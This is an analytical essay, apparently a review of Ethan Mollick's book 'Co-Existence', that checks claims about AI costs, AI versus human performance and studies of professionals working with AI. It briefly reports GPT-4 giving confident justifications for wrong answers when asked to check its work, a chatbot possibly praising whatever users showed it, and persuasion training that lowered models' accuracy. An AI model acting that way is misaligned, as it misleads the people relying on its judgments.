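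He also leaves out the dates. A fall from 30 cents to 0.04 cents is 750-fold (Roodman and Bye give 725-fold, presumably from unrounded prices). Because the post is about 30 months of progress, a reader could easily assume that the fall took that long, which would be about 14-fold a year. It actually took a little under 18 months. Over a full 18 months, the rate would be 750^(12/18), or about 83-fold a year, so the actual rate was slightly higher.

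That is far above Roodman and Bye's general estimate of 13-fold a year, which would have cut the price 47-fold in 18 months.

### Why one price can fall so much faster than the average

The main reason is that the example starts when the 75 per cent score was new. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra for it until competitors catch up. The GPQA example covers mostly the early, steep part of that decline, while the average also includes slower declines in the cost of older scores.

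How fast prices fall also depends on difficulty. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) divided models into bands by their GPQA Diamond scores. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Roodman and Bye found that the rate also varies by type of task, with falls of 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only seven- to tenfold for games and puzzles.

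A single pricing decision can also change a comparison of two models substantially. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent (Willison, 2026). It credited its larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding ways to run the models more efficiently. Roodman and Bye published in September, after the cut, but don't specify in their summary which price they used. If they used the new price, the fall at the old price would have been about 145-fold, or 28-fold a year.

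Other researchers get lower averages, largely because they measure something different:

| Source | What they hold fixed | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, GPQA example | A 75% score | January 2025 to mid-2026 | about 80-fold |
| Roodman and Bye, average | A score on one of five benchmarks | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A score on one of three benchmarks | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
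| Zhu | Capability, across all models with scores | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Zhu's figure covers almost the same months as the GPQA example, but it tracks the whole range of models for sale, not just the cheapest one that reaches a given score. The index measures the price of *tokens*, the word fragments that AI companies charge for, and ignores how many tokens an answer takes. Adjusted for capability, the price per token fell about 40 per cent a year, though other statistical choices give figures between 29 and 59 per cent. The list prices of existing models fell only 7 per cent a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that were more capable at similar prices, so a company that stays with the same model gets hardly any of it.

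These figures are also the prices AI companies charge, and companies can sell below cost to win customers. Zhu warns that in such a market the price may be far from what it costs to run the model.

### Why a task can cost more

Mollick writes that prices have dropped even as ability has increased. Prices have dropped for levels of ability that earlier models had already reached, but the newest ability tends to get more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose three- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned longer before answering. When the researchers held spending constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast.

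Agents add to the bill because they use so many tokens. The cloud consultancy DoiT describes a preprint in which agents on coding tasks used up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a coding conversation, and up to 30 times as many on one run as on another. Suppose a chatbot's answer takes 2,000 tokens at $13 per million, which costs 2.6 cents. A year later the price has fallen 13-fold to $1 per million, but the user now gives the job to an agent that uses two million tokens. The job costs $2, or about 77 times as much, though it may well be worth it because the agent does far more work.

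People's time often costs more than the AI. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* recommends adding up everything a company spends on a kind of task, including staff time, review and repeated attempts, and dividing by the number of tasks done well enough. OpenAI uses this to argue that an expensive model can be the better buy. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells expensive models, but the formula is sensible. Suppose an AI attempts 100 tasks at ten cents each, and an employee who earns $40 an hour spends three minutes checking each result and accepts 75 of them. The AI costs $10 and the checking $200, so each accepted result costs $2.80. If the AI were free, each would still cost $2.67.

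Zhu couldn't establish that the price per completed task had fallen once quality was taken into account. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's estimate, since Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the estimate's lowest prices. Zhu also had to assume that each model had always used as many tokens per task as it did in the summer of 2026.

### How the charts were made, and what readers can check

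Mollick gave the job to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, in a product where one "orchestrator" agent assigns parts of the work to others and reports back. He gave it a couple of sentences of suggestions. The agents took minutes to do the research, graphs, layouts, images and citations, which he says would have taken him hours. He had them make many versions, picked some and responded to others with remarks such as "make it better". He offers the charts as an example of the conjurer's way of working.

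The agents were right to correct his 28 months to 30, because 2 April 2024 to 20 October 2026 is 30 months and 18 days. The price chart takes more effort to check, but Roodman and Bye have published their data and code, so a reader can find out which models and prices produced the two figures. Choosing the best-looking of several charts doesn't check the month count or the price figures.

The counts are the hardest to check because Mollick doesn't explain in his text what he counted as a separate model, a lead or a modern smartphone. Epoch AI publishes its scores, so a reader could count the models above GPT-4, but its data list Claude Opus 4.6 at least five times, once for each setting at which someone tested it. A reader who arrived at 150 or 250 couldn't tell whether the agents had made a mistake or followed a different rule.

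## AI and people on the same task: the book's own examples checked

A time horizon describes how long a task AI can finish, while the jagged frontier is a claim about which tasks it can do well. The website for *Co-Existence* illustrates the frontier with seven examples from the book. The four strengths are the Olympiad medal, the legal briefs, poems that readers mistake for human work, and political arguments tailored to a particular person. The three weaknesses are counting objects, staying consistent in long conversations, and saying "I don't know" at the right time. Researchers have tested versions of all seven, though seldom exactly as the website describes them.

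### The Olympiad gold medal

Mollick writes at the start of the published excerpt that in 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, a group of the world's best forecasters had to predict the year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The question was part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 participants were a mix of experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions.

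AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent. In an earlier interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Mollick described this as about 2.5 per cent of superforecasters expecting a gold medal. That is a different claim, because everyone in a group can give an event a 2 per cent chance without anyone expecting it to happen.

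The same forecasters also underestimated AI on three other benchmarks. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, but they also failed to beat one that assumes nothing will change, partly because many of the tournament's questions concerned slow-moving quantities. Their record therefore seems to give only limited support to Mollick's argument for planning around the curve.

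Contestants at the Olympiad get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day to solve them. Graders award up to seven points for each proof, so a perfect score is 42. About the top 8 per cent of contestants receive gold. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, enough for silver, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the computation took two to three days. A year later an advanced version of DeepMind's Gemini model read the problems in ordinary English and wrote its proofs within the contest's time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it solved five of the six problems for 35 points, and that the Olympiad's coordinators graded it by the criteria they use for students. Willison noted that OpenAI's model solved the same five problems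 and missed the sixth.

How it happened surprised even well-informed observers. Shortly before the contest, an essay from Epoch AI put the chance of gold at 70 per cent for AlphaProof, the specialised Google system that had done most of the work in 2024. It gave only a 5 per cent chance that a general language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, usually the two hardest, or find a qualitatively creative solution. Both companies' models solved problem 3.

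The comparison drew fair objections. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* pointed out that the models often write several solutions and grade them to select the strongest, which no student has time to do. Google had also given Gemini a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints. The systems that won gold were not for sale. When the testing site MathArena gave the same exam to five models that were for sale, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, none produced a completely correct solution.

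Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 maths Olympiad and was the lightest of a family of three. Huawei also announced a perfect score. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, and that all four leading models did when an investor, Deedy Das, gave them the questions himself.

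A perfect score also avoids a problem that Epoch AI had raised about medals. The points needed for gold depend on how the students do that year, so an AI could win or miss it because of how hard people found the problems. But even a perfect score doesn't show how the model solved the problems. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of 2024 through a long, tedious analysis of cases.

Since the Olympiad, AI has moved on to mathematical research. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. In 2026, AI solved one long-standing open problem after another.

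### Poems by people and by machines

AI poetry met a version of the "passes for human" standard years before ChatGPT. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, summarises the earlier experiments. In 2018, a thousand online workers tried to tell verses by a program called Deep-speare from human ones and were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An expert rated the program's rhyme and metre above the human poets' but its emotion and readability below theirs. In 2024, Porter and Machery ran a similar test with poems by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Non-expert readers were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

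Some training in literature doesn't seem to help much. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 32 humanities students and 18 graduates each judged whether a human or an AI had written six poems, three by established poets and three by an AI poet the researchers named Naomi Efron. They attributed 54 per cent of the human poems and 52 per cent of the AI poems to a human. They were right in 153 of 300 judgments, or 51 per cent. The sample is small, so the study could have missed a modest ability to tell the poems apart.

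A score below 50 per cent is odder than one at 50, because it means readers are using a clue that misleads them. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), that clue was how much they liked a poem. Participants rated ten poems and then guessed who wrote them. They took 61 per cent of the AI's poems for human work, but only 55 per cent of the human ones, and were right 47.3 per cent of the time. They also liked the AI's poems better, giving them 5.30 on a seven-point scale against 4.18 for the human poems. Whoever had written a poem, readers who rated it highly were more likely to credit a person. They judged the poems they liked best to be human 73 per cent of the time, and the other poems 52 per cent. They assumed that good poems come from people, but in this set the better-liked poems mostly came from the AI.

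Whether the AI's writing is good depends on who is reading. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) used literary excerpts, not poems, and had 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compare AI texts with those of expert writers. When the AI worked from instructions and examples alone, the odds that a trained reader would choose the human text were six to eight times the odds of choosing the AI's, while general readers favoured the AI's. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, which suggests they were responding to something in the texts. But after the researchers trained a model further on a single author's complete works, the trained readers also preferred the AI's writing.

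So the website's example holds, and has held for some time with ordinary readers. It's a weaker achievement than the Olympiad medal. A blind test of single poems can't show whether a model's poems resemble one another, and studies reviewed in the Czech paper found AI poetry less varied than human poetry, with a poorer vocabulary, though those studies used older models.

### The expensive attorney

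The best-known comparisons of AI with lawyers cover parts of legal work. For its *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025), Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, gave lawyers and several commercial AI tools seven kinds of task. The AI tools did better on four, including summarising documents and answering questions about them, and matched the lawyers at putting events in order. The lawyers did better at marking up contract changes and at research in companies' filings with the US financial regulator. In a second round later that year, on legal research questions, the lawyers averaged 69 per cent and every AI product, including ordinary ChatGPT, scored higher.

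Nobody in either round had to write a whole brief, the written argument a lawyer submits to a court. Writing a brief requires research and summary, but also deciding which arguments to leave out. To test Mollick's example directly, experienced judges would have to read complete briefs on the same case without knowing who wrote them, and the testers would have to define "expensive attorney". The lawyers in the Vals tests provided a baseline, but they were not a sample of the most highly paid advocates.

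AI's best-known failure in law is inventing precedents. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and by late 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued hundreds of court decisions around the world involving similar inventions. These decisions are a poor guide to the average brief, because courts don't remark on AI citations that are correct. But they do show why "as good as" needs care in law, since a brief can be better written than an attorney's and still do the client more harm if one of its cases doesn't exist. Mollick's example was plausible when he wrote it and is more plausible with the models of late 2026, but there is much less evidence for it than for mathematics.

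### Persuasion, with and without tailoring

Mollick's example about politics joins two claims: that AI argues persuasively, and that it does so by fitting the argument to the person.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that best supports the combination. Nine hundred people held short online debates on social and political questions, some against another person and some against GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants stated how far they agreed with the proposition before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that participants came to agree more with its side were 81 per cent higher than with a human opponent who had no such facts. Without them, GPT-4 did about as well as a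 person.

It is unclear whether the tailoring made the difference. Measuring its effect requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the facts, and 900 people spread over several conditions are rather few for that.

Researchers have since made the comparison in much larger experiments. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added less than one percentage point to the shift in opinion. Other changes had much larger effects. Further training for persuasion made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked best. The changes that made models more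 persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found a similar result in an earlier experiment with 8,587 people. GPT-4's political messages changed minds, but messages tailored to the recipient's demographic profile were no more persuasive than general ones.

AI's arguments can persuade people without being tailored to them. In Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. The setting makes the AI look somewhat more persuasive than it would be in ordinary life, because the participants had agreed to the conversation, and most voters would not sit through a discussion with the other side's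 chatbot.

The website says AI can tailor an argument "to one person's psychology". Most of these experiments gave the model only a few demographic facts, which are a crude guide to anyone's psychology, and a model that had read years of someone's messages might gain more from tailoring. On present evidence, though, tailoring matters less than the arguments themselves, so a campaign that wanted to change votes with AI would do better to work on its arguments than on profiles of the voters.

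### Three things AI was supposed to do badly

Unlike the studies above, most of those behind the weak spots measure how often AI fails and assume that people would succeed.

Counting is the clearest case. For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered familiar pictures, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked leading models to count the stripes or legs. The models counted correctly about 17 per cent of the time. They had little trouble with the unaltered versions, so their answers apparently reflected what such pictures usually contain. A person who looks at the altered logo for two seconds sees four stripes. But these pictures were designed to mislead, so a low score on them doesn't mean that a model will miscount the chairs in a photograph of a dining room.

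*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-controlled experiment on long conversations. The researchers took tasks with complete instructions, such as writing a short program, and split the instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39 per cent lower on average than when the models received everything at once. Nearly all of the loss disappeared when the researchers put the pieces into one message, so most of it came from spreading them across several messages. The models tended to guess at missing details early, produce a full answer too soon and then stick to it. An agent that receives the whole assignment at the start avoids this problem, although it can still lose track of a condition later in a long job.

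The difficulty with "I don't know" has a simple explanation in how companies and researchers score models. On most benchmarks a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing. A model that guesses can therefore only gain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose to tell the model that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. If its chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

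*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 per cent, an error costs three points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering and does better to abstain.

OpenAI, where three of the paper's authors worked, gave an example of how much the scoring matters. On a set of hard factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. The older model scores two points higher under the usual scoring, which counts only correct answers, but 47 points lower if a point is subtracted for each error.

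So by August 2025 a small commercial model could already say "I don't know" to about half the questions on a difficult test, but it often failed to do so when it should have. The newer model answered 48 per cent of the questions and got more than half of those wrong.

All three results come from 2025 models, so this is probably the most outdated part of the website's map. Mollick's own remarks on "Jagged AGI" in November also suggest this. It's safer to treat the three weak spots as a record of where AI failed in the year or so before he finished the draft, and to test a current model before relying on them. It's also doubtful whether all three are as easy for people as the website says. Anyone can count five cups, but people contradict themselves in long conversations, and some never say "I don't know".

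### Diagnosing simulated patients

Medicine has produced one of the most lopsided comparisons so far. On 22 October 2026, two days after *Co-Existence* went on sale, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in the journal *Science*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. They had to ask questions and order tests to obtain information before they named a disease, which is closer to a doctor's reasoning than a multiple-choice exam. Microsoft AI (2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, gives the results:

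| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Giving the physicians access to reference materials addresses a complaint about an earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which Microsoft released in June 2025. In that version, 21 doctors had to work without books or searches and got 20 per cent right. The cases are also unusually hard, because the journal prints ones that puzzled the doctors involved. A generalist with such a patient would normally call a specialist.

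The emergency cases are the more telling test, and on these the gap shrinks from 47 points to 33, which is still very large. But the physicians' score of 47 per cent is hard to reconcile with their record at work. A 2022 review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality estimated that about 6 per cent of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error. The two figures measure different things, since many patients go home safely without an exact diagnosis. Still, if competent doctors are wrong more often than right in this format, it must leave out some of what they rely on at work.

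Simulated cases leave out much of what doctors deal with in practice. The doctor can't see that a patient is grey and sweating, or press on an abdomen. The simulated patient doesn't forget a medicine, lie about drinking or leave before the test results come back. Every case has a disease to find, whereas much of a generalist's skill lies in recognising the many patients who need no further tests. The study is strong evidence that AI reasons about written symptoms better than most generalists do. But no one's health depended on the answers, so only a trial with real patients could establish whether using AI would make them healthier.

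### From a task to a job

To compare AI with people, a researcher has to choose the task, give both the same information and decide in advance what counts as a good result. In most jobs, those three steps are part of the work.

Mathematics shows this best, because AI now clearly leads on set problems there. The AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026) that he solves a problem as part of a broader programme, and that the models "don't have broader agendas". Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University, expects mathematicians to spend more of their time setting directions, judging which ideas are deep and connecting problems to larger questions, none of which Olympiads test. But AI has tended to pass the limits people name in this way, and models that now produce research results within an hour may come to choose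 their own questions too.

AI's success at a task is also weak evidence of how much the activity around it will change. In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, Bradford (2026), a high school student in New York, draws on first-hand knowledge of the contests. He thinks Olympiad problems test a real ability, rejecting the view that they are too artificial, and that AI has more or less solved the contest. Yet he sees no great improvement in what students can do, and results in supervised exams have hardly changed. The exception is a take-home test in Canada that could lead to a place on the national team. The mark needed to advance rose to a perfect score for the first time, and the organisers dropped the test because they feared cheating.

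Something similar is happening to adults. Etingof and Gerovitch argue that a mathematician's papers no longer show much about the person who submits them, and want departments to hire based on talks, discussion and oral exams instead. If they are right, comparing finished products will become a poor way to judge both people and AI.

Most of these experiments also compare AI with people, though many people will work with AI. Suppose that MAI-DxO is right in 80 per cent of emergency cases and a physician in 47 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be wrong in 0.20 × 0.53, or about 11 per cent, of cases, so at least one would be right in the other 89 per cent. The pair would reach 89 per cent only if the physician could always tell which diagnosis was right when they disagreed. Their accuracy would be 80 per cent if the physician always accepted the AI's diagnosis and 47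 per cent if the physician always overruled it.

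## Experiments on professionals working with AI

A doctor who consults MAI-DxO has to decide when to overrule it, and people in other professions face the same decision whenever they work with AI. In 2023, Mollick helped run the best-known experiment on how well professionals make that decision, with management consultants as the participants. The term "jagged frontier" comes from that experiment.

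### The consultants and GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a firm that hires about 1 per cent of its applicants. A journal published the final version in March 2026, but the researchers had released their first results in September 2023, and the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. The experiment therefore shows how highly trained people worked with an early chatbot, and its figures don't apply to current models.

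Every consultant first did a task without AI, so that the researchers could measure their skill. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4 in a chat window, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. Their performance could affect their annual bonus, so they had good reason to try hard.

About half of them, 385 people, worked on a project that the researchers had already checked GPT-4 could help with. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market, and their 18 tasks included proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, drafting a press release and writing a memo to inspire the staff. The other 373 worked on a case that GPT-4 would get wrong without a lot of guidance. They had to work out which of a company's brands could grow most. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders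 included details that changed the answer.

| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: share who chose the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
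| Brand case: how well argued, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, the consultants with AI completed 12 per cent more tasks and took 25 per cent less time. Graders who didn't know who had used AI rated those consultants' answers 32 per cent higher. Consultants who had done worse on the first task gained the most, though the better ones gained too.

When people with experience in footwear design graded the whole project again, they found even larger gains, of 36 to 39 per cent, which suggests that the original graders weren't just swayed by polished prose. The gain was only 12 to 14 per cent when design students rated the creativity of single ideas, so GPT-4 may have helped more with developing ideas than with coming up with them.

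On the brand case, consultants with AI worked faster than those without it but were wrong more often. Across the two AI groups, 65 per cent chose the right brand, 19 percentage points lower than without AI. Consultants who received training did worse than those given GPT-4 without it, perhaps because the training made them trust the tool more, although the difference could be due to chance.

AI also made wrong answers more convincing. Graders who didn't know which brand was right rated how well the consultants argued, and they gave AI users higher marks whether or not their answers were correct. A manager who read only the recommendations would have had a harder time spotting the wrong ones.

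We can't tell from the experiment how often AI does this kind of damage, because it included only one such case, which the researchers built for the purpose.

### How the consultants used it

The researchers looked at how some consultants had solved the brand case even though they used GPT-4. They found two patterns, the centaurs and cyborgs that Mollick later wrote about in *Co-Intelligence*. They borrowed "centaur" from the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who had used it for people and computers playing together. A cyborg might start a sentence and let GPT-4 write the rest.

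Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) later added a third category in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*. They used nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and 244 consultants, the same number as had AI on the brand case, to sort the consultants by how they had worked with it. They classed 60 per cent as cyborgs and only 14 per cent as centaurs. The other 27 per cent were "self-automators", who gave GPT-4 the data and instructions and accepted what it wrote with few or no changes.

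The centaurs chose the right brand most often. Cyborgs argued as persuasively as centaurs, but GPT-4's output sometimes persuaded them to accept a wrong answer. When they asked it to check its work, as careful users are supposed to, it produced confident justifications for its mistake. The self-automators worked fast, but their recommendations were the least persuasive, and Candelon and colleagues think this group learned nothing about the subject or the tool.

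This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the consultants chose their own way of working. Only about 34 consultants were centaurs, and they may have been better analysts to begin with.

The self-automators resemble Mollick's conjurers, except that conjurers judge the AI's output. In 2023, more than a quarter of these consultants mostly skipped that step, although they knew the firm was assessing them. Current agents make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, so skipping the check is safer but probably also more tempting.

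### What it costs to miss the frontier

The results can be used to estimate how AI affects someone whose work is mostly inside the frontier. Suppose a consultant has ten jobs, eight like the shoe project and two like the brand case. Without AI, each shoe job takes her 84 minutes and each brand job 38, and she gets 16 per cent of the brand jobs wrong. With AI, using the average of the two AI groups, the jobs take 63 and 28 minutes, and she gets 35 per cent of the brand jobs wrong. Suppose also that each wrong recommendation takes two working days, or 16 hours, to correct.

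| Use of AI | Hours of work | Expected wrong recommendations | Hours including repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 0.32 | 17.6 |
| For all ten jobs | 9.3 | 0.70 | 20.5 |
| Only for the eight shoe jobs | 9.7 | 0.32 | 14.8 |

AI saves her nearly three hours if she recognises the two brand jobs and does them herself. Otherwise it adds nearly three hours to her work, even though it helps with eight of her ten jobs and makes all ten faster.

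Using AI for every job beats using none if a wrong recommendation takes less than about eight hours to repair. Using it only for the shoe jobs beats using it for everything if a mistake takes more than about 50 minutes to repair. Recognising the hard cases is therefore nearly always worthwhile, but failing to recognise them is disastrous only when mistakes take a long time to repair. The calculation leaves out the higher quality of the shoe jobs done with AI, which favours using it, and the mistakes that nobody notices, which count against it.

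The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4, and they knew this kind of problem well because the brand case resembled the ones BCG uses in job interviews. Many still failed to see that they should solve it themselves. A simpler rule is to decide when to use AI by which tasks matter most. Arnold, for example, lets AI summarise the circulars she receives each week but always does the first reading of her research data herself.

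### A chatbot in place of a colleague

Mollick also worked on a second large experiment, at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, between May and July 2024. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a chatbot can do for people what a colleague does. The first version of the study covered 776 employees, and the journal version covers 791.

New products at the company usually begin in small teams that combine research and development with the commercial side. The researchers gave employees one day to develop a proposal for a real problem from their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming. They randomly assigned employees to work alone or with someone from the other side, and with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Those given the chatbot also received an hour's training.

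Outside experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI. Compared with people who worked alone without it, the average scores were higher by these amounts:

- pairs without AI: 0.24 standard deviations, or about 6 per cent
- individuals with AI: 0.37 standard deviations, or about 10 per cent
- pairs with AI: 0.39 standard deviations, or about 10 per cent

(A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. In a typical bell-shaped distribution, a gain of 0.37 would lift a middling proposal above about 64 per cent of the others.)

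One person with a chatbot therefore did at least as well as two people without one. Pairs gained less from AI. Those who had it scored 0.15 standard deviations above those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers compare this with the gain of 0.37 for people working alone, and roughly estimate that 60 per cent of the individual gain came from AI doing some of what a colleague would have done.

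Colleagues contribute, among other things, knowledge of another field. Among employees working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose ideas about the market. With AI, this difference disappeared, and the more balanced proposals were no worse. For employees who seldom worked on new products, working with a colleague but without AI barely improved results, while using a chatbot raised them by 0.32 standard deviations.

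However, people with AI were worse at choosing among their ideas. Each participant or pair had to produce five ideas and develop one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people with AI. The ideas picked by people with AI were still better on average, because their five ideas were better to begin with. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have praised whatever people showed it, or that people understood ideas less well if they hadn't worked them out themselves. Either would be a problem for conjurers, because their main job is to choose.

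*The Cybernetic Teammate* has clear limits. The pairs were mostly strangers who met online for a day, so they probably lacked much of what makes a team good. The company also gave money to the Harvard institute behind the research, and four company employees co-wrote the paper.

A bigger limitation of both experiments is that neither included a group in which GPT-4 did the work alone. In many of the Procter & Gamble proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came straight from the chatbot, so it's hard to tell how much the people added. Measuring that would have made it easier to assess Mollick's view that people still have an important role.

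### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR, which developed the time horizon, got a very different result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years.

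The programmers listed 246 real jobs that took an average of two hours each. One was to fix a tool for splitting text into sentences, which treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. Each job was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid the use of AI. Defining the jobs first was important because AI can make people look more productive if it writes longer code or if they split one job into several.

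When they could use AI, the programmers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the jobs took 19 per cent longer with AI. Experts outside the study had also predicted savings, of 39 per cent among economists and 38 per cent among machine learning specialists.

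With so few programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent. METR (2025) was much more confident that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. The employees at Procter & Gamble misjudged AI in the opposite direction. Their proposals improved with AI, but those who used it were about nine percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top tenth. These misjudgements are a good reason to be careful with the executives' accounts of hugely productive small teams that Mollick reports.

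### Why the results differ

The programmers had newer and better models than the consultants, so the age of the tools can't explain the contrast. There is also evidence that AI can speed up programming. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and found that AI cut their time by about 21 per cent, though with a wide margin of error. Those engineers used Google's own AI tools from the summer of 2024.

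The people and their tasks explain more. METR's programmers knew their projects extremely well, so AI could add little, and much of what they knew was probably not written down where AI could find it. The consultants had to invent a shoe, which was outside their usual work. METR's outside contractors knew the code far less well than its own staff and took many times as long to make the same repairs. An AI that would save such a contractor hours could easily slow down the person who maintains the code.

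The experiments also measured different things. In the BCG and Procter & Gamble experiments, graders scored documents, and nobody had to make the products described. METR measured the time until the work was finished, including any changes another programmer asked for, on projects with very high standards. If AI produces a good draft quickly but the last repairs take hours, scoring the draft will show a gain and timing the finished work will show a loss. Both results would be correct, but an employer should probably care more about the time to finish.

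AI may no longer slow programmers down. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time for the original programmers and 4 per cent less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

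They also think the data are unreliable, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back some tasks. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made it harder to recruit people.

Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that take ten hours each without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours and the other two to one hour, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26 per cent. If she keeps the last two out of the experiment because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the researchers measure a fall from 80 hours to 72, or 10 per cent. Because of such omissions, Becker and colleagues believe the true saving was probably larger than they measured.

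### From chatbots to agents

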